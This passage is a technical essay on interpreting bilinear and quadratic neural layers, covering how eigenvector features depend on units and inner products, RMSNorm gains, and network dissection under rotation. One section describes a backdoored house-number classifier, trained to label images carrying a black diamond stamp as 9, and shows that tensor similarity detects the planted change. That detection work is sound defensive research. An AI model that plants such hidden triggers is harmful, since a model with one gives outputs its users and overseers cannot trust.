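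We can understand this circuit more directly by factoring the approximation:

0.62(e_1·x)^2 − 0.66(e_2·x)^2 ≈ ((0.79e_1 + 0.81e_2)·x)((0.79e_1 − 0.81e_2)·x)

According to Pearce and colleagues, features for negation and for negative sentiment barely activate the output on their own but activate it strongly together. A product behaves this way when one factor responds to negation and the other to sentiment. The two eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of these factors, so each combines both concepts. Here the bilinear unit probably describes the computation better than its eigenvectors do.

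Pearce and colleagues also tested many features at once, in the story model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, counting only inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

These numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. On one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change, so a low correlation may reflect a poor choice of output directions.

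Most deployed language models still use gated units. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that a bilinear layer therefore requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had found a possible alternative, which is to gradually make a pretrained model's gates linear during further training. They did this with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, over 400 million tokens, and the loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its gates. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) instead approximates ordinary layers by polynomials, which leaves the model unchanged but introduces an approximation error.

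### Stretching one input changes the features

As in the one-output square network, the function determines S regardless of how the hidden units are mixed. But the eigenvectors of S also depend on an inner product on the inputs, which defines lengths and right angles.

Consider the function

f(x) = 16x_1^2 + 18x_1x_2 + 16x_2^2

and suppose that we measure the first input in a unit twice as large, so that x_1 = 2y_1 and x_2 = y_2. The function then becomes 64y_1^2 + 36y_1y_2 + 16y_2^2.

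| | Original units | Larger unit for the first input |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | (16, 9) and (9, 16) | (64, 18) and (18, 16) |
| Eigenvalues | 25 and 7 | 70 and 10 |
| Eigenvectors | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) and (1, −3) |
| Features in terms of x_1 and x_2 | x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2 | 3x_1 + 2x_2 and x_1 − 6x_2 |

Had the eigenvectors corresponded, the last row would contain the same two features twice, up to scale. Instead, the change of unit has given us a different decomposition of the same function:

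12.5(x_1 + x_2)^2 + 3.5(x_1 − x_2)^2 = 1.75(3x_1 + 2x_2)^2 + 0.25(x_1 − 6x_2)^2

On the input (1, 0), the second feature contributes 3.5 in the first version and 0.25 in the second. The ratio of the eigenvalues also changes, from about 3.6 to 7, so whether a spectrum looks low-rank also depends on the units. Only the exact rank and the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues stay the same.

If we allow coordinates that combine several inputs, the eigenvectors can give any equivalent network with n independent neurons. For such a network with readouts of 1 or −1, we can pick distinct positive numbers c_i and use (w_i·x)/c_i as the new coordinates. The matrix is then diagonal, with entries c_i^2 or −c_i^2, and its eigenvectors are that network's neurons. Choosing an inner product therefore amounts to choosing a point in the fiber.

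Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular, but a network's neurons need not be. In the earlier two-output example, the function determines neurons along (2, 1) and (1, 1), which are only 18 degrees apart. If we apply the eigenvector method to either output alone, the leading eigenvector is within about 5 degrees of (2, 1), but the second is more than 70 degrees from (1, 1). Comparing the two outputs recovers both neurons, and this still works if we stretch the inputs, because the comparison uses no inner product. The factors of the negation circuit also don't depend on the inner product once we decide to keep only two eigenvectors, though that decision does depend on it.

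Pearce and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that nothing guarantees that an eigenvector represents a single concept, and they expect orthogonality to limit interpretability when the spectrum has high rank. Features in a high-dimensional space may happen to be nearly perpendicular when only two or three eigenvectors are important, but with hundreds, the method must force many overlapping features into perpendicular directions. They suggest applying sparse dictionary methods to the layer's weights to remove the orthogonality requirement.

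Even a leading eigenvector can combine concepts. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found a leading eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched 1s with different slants. They expect this to be more common in language models, where most features are inactive on any given input and can share an eigenvector without interfering.

### When lengths on the input mean something

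Among all inputs of length 1, the leading positive eigenvector maximizes the output. This is a reasonable way to choose a feature if a given change in length means the same thing in every direction.

Pixels come close to meeting this condition, since they all measure brightness on the same scale. Training with noise also builds this inner product into the network. If independent noise with variance s^2 is added to each input, the output x^T S x varies with variance

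4s^2|Sx|^2 + 2s^4 tr(S^2)

The last term contains the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S, measured in ordinary pixel units. In such a network, these eigenvalues describe how sensitive the output is to the noise used in training.

However, Pearce and colleagues compute their eigenvectors after the linear embedding and then map them back to pixels. The eigenvectors therefore depend on a choice of inner product that the function does not determine. Let E be the embedding matrix, and let the rows of W and V be the weight vectors w_i and v_i. For any invertible matrix M, replacing E with ME, W with WM^(−1) and V with VM^(−1) leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged. The pictures stay the same if M is a rotation but usually change if M stretches the embedding.

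Weight decay reduces this ambiguity. For a given function of this form, the sum of the squared entries of the three matrices is smallest over all M when EE^T = W^TW + V^TV. If both sides of this equation have full rank, only rotations then remain free. This may be one reason why the pictures agreed so well between runs. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on weight decay can instead compute the eigenvectors of E^T S E, the interaction matrix for the pixels, which depends only on the function.

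Transformers with RMSNorm involve a very similar choice. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained number, its gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, explains that absorbing the gains into the next weights leaves the function unchanged and makes all rotations of the coordinates available as symmetries. For a bilinear layer, absorbing them replaces S by GSG, where G is the diagonal matrix of gains, which is the stretching from the two-input example. Sweeney checked five public models and found no two coordinates with equal gains in every normalization layer, so the difference arises in real models.

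It seems better to absorb the gains before computing eigenvectors, because the architecture then gives every input to the layer the same length. Rotating the coordinates rotates the eigenvectors with them, so the features stay the same.

We could also let the data define the inner product, by first transforming the inputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The resulting features no longer depend on the original units, provided that the eigenvalues are distinct. But they do depend on the data set, and avoiding this was one of the attractions of reading features off the weights.

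Training gives another argument for eigenvectors. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* that gradient flow can learn the singular directions of a target matrix T independently. For a symmetric T, these are its eigenvectors. But they assume that the learned matrix S already lines up with these directions, which they expect from small initial weights, and that the loss is the sum of squared entries of S − T. This loss weights all pairs of inputs equally. When inputs are correlated or have very different variances, the prediction error weights the pairs differently, and the directions can influence one another. The result therefore supports eigenvectors mainly where we already had a reason to trust the inner product.

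### Comparing whole layers instead of their parts

Some questions about a network do not require individual features. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare bilinear models through the polynomials they compute. Their tensor similarity is the average product of two models' outputs on standard normal inputs, divided by the models' typical output sizes. For bilinear layers without biases and with one output, the average product is

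2 tr(ST) + (tr S)(tr T)

where S and T are the two matrices. The similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, however the hidden units are arranged.

They tested the measure on a classifier for photographs of house numbers. Partway through training, they began stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labeling those images 9. The classifier learned to answer 9 for 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. The table gives the average similarity between training snapshots from the same side of this change, minus the average similarity between snapshots from opposite sides.

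| What the measure compares | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The outputs on stamped images showed the change most clearly, but that test requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and located it in the right output. The similarity still depends on the inner product, because stretching an input changes which differences count as large. But stretching cannot make two different functions equal, so a similarity of exactly 1 means the same thing in any units.

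Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, found a similar contrast between individual features and the space they span together. They trained autoencoders with quadratic features on the internal activity of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model, so they didn't need a bilinear one. Between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of a sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15–50%, while the spaces spanned by all the features agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. These autoencoders are different solutions to a training problem and are not related by exact symmetries, but they give an analyst the same reason to trust the shared space more than any one feature.

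When Dooms and colleagues forced each feature in their autoencoders to use few squares, five dimensions captured most features well. Without this constraint, most features had full rank. The low rank therefore came from the constraint, and we should not assume that bilinear layers in large models will have it by default.

### What happens when interpretable neurons are rotated

Godfrey and colleagues studied the choice of basis by testing whether individual neurons are more interpretable than rotated combinations of them. They used network dissection, a method by Bau and co-authors that compares a unit's strongest activations with image regions that people have labelled with concepts. For each unit, the method marks the regions with the top 0.5% of activations. The unit counts as interpretable if, for some concept, the area shared by the marked and labelled regions is more than 4% of the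 total area the two cover.

Godfrey and colleagues applied gradually larger random rotations to the activations of three image classifiers and measured the share of interpretable units each time:

| Network | Activation function on the tested output | Share of interpretable units under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | falls |
| ResNet-50, modified | none | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | rises |

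The modified ResNet-50 is the most useful comparison because it differs from the standard one mainly in the missing ReLU. It still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, so a failure to learn does not explain the result. The drop in interpretable units in the standard network supports the idea that ReLU makes its neurons a special basis. But the networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, which left less room for a drop. In layers inside the residual blocks, the share of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation.

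None of these networks used squared activations. If the intertwiner group explains the drop for ReLU, we might expect a drop for squared activations too, since the intertwiner groups of both activations preserve the coordinate axes. But Godfrey and colleagues rotated the activations after the ReLU, while the rotations that preserve a one-output network with squared activations act before the squaring. Repeating their test on squared neurons would therefore not compare equivalent networks.

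A suitable test would be to rotate the input weights of a trained one-output square network, confirm that the outputs stay the same, and apply network dissection to the new squared activations. If fewer units were interpretable after the rotation, the initial weights or the optimizer must have favoured the original basis.

The rotation experiments also don't test whether eigenvectors are good features. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so every basis in these tests is perpendicular under the same inner product. To test the assumption behind the eigenvector method, we would have to stretch the inputs of a bilinear layer, adjust its weights to keep the function the same, and check whether the new eigenvectors are less interpretable than the old ones.
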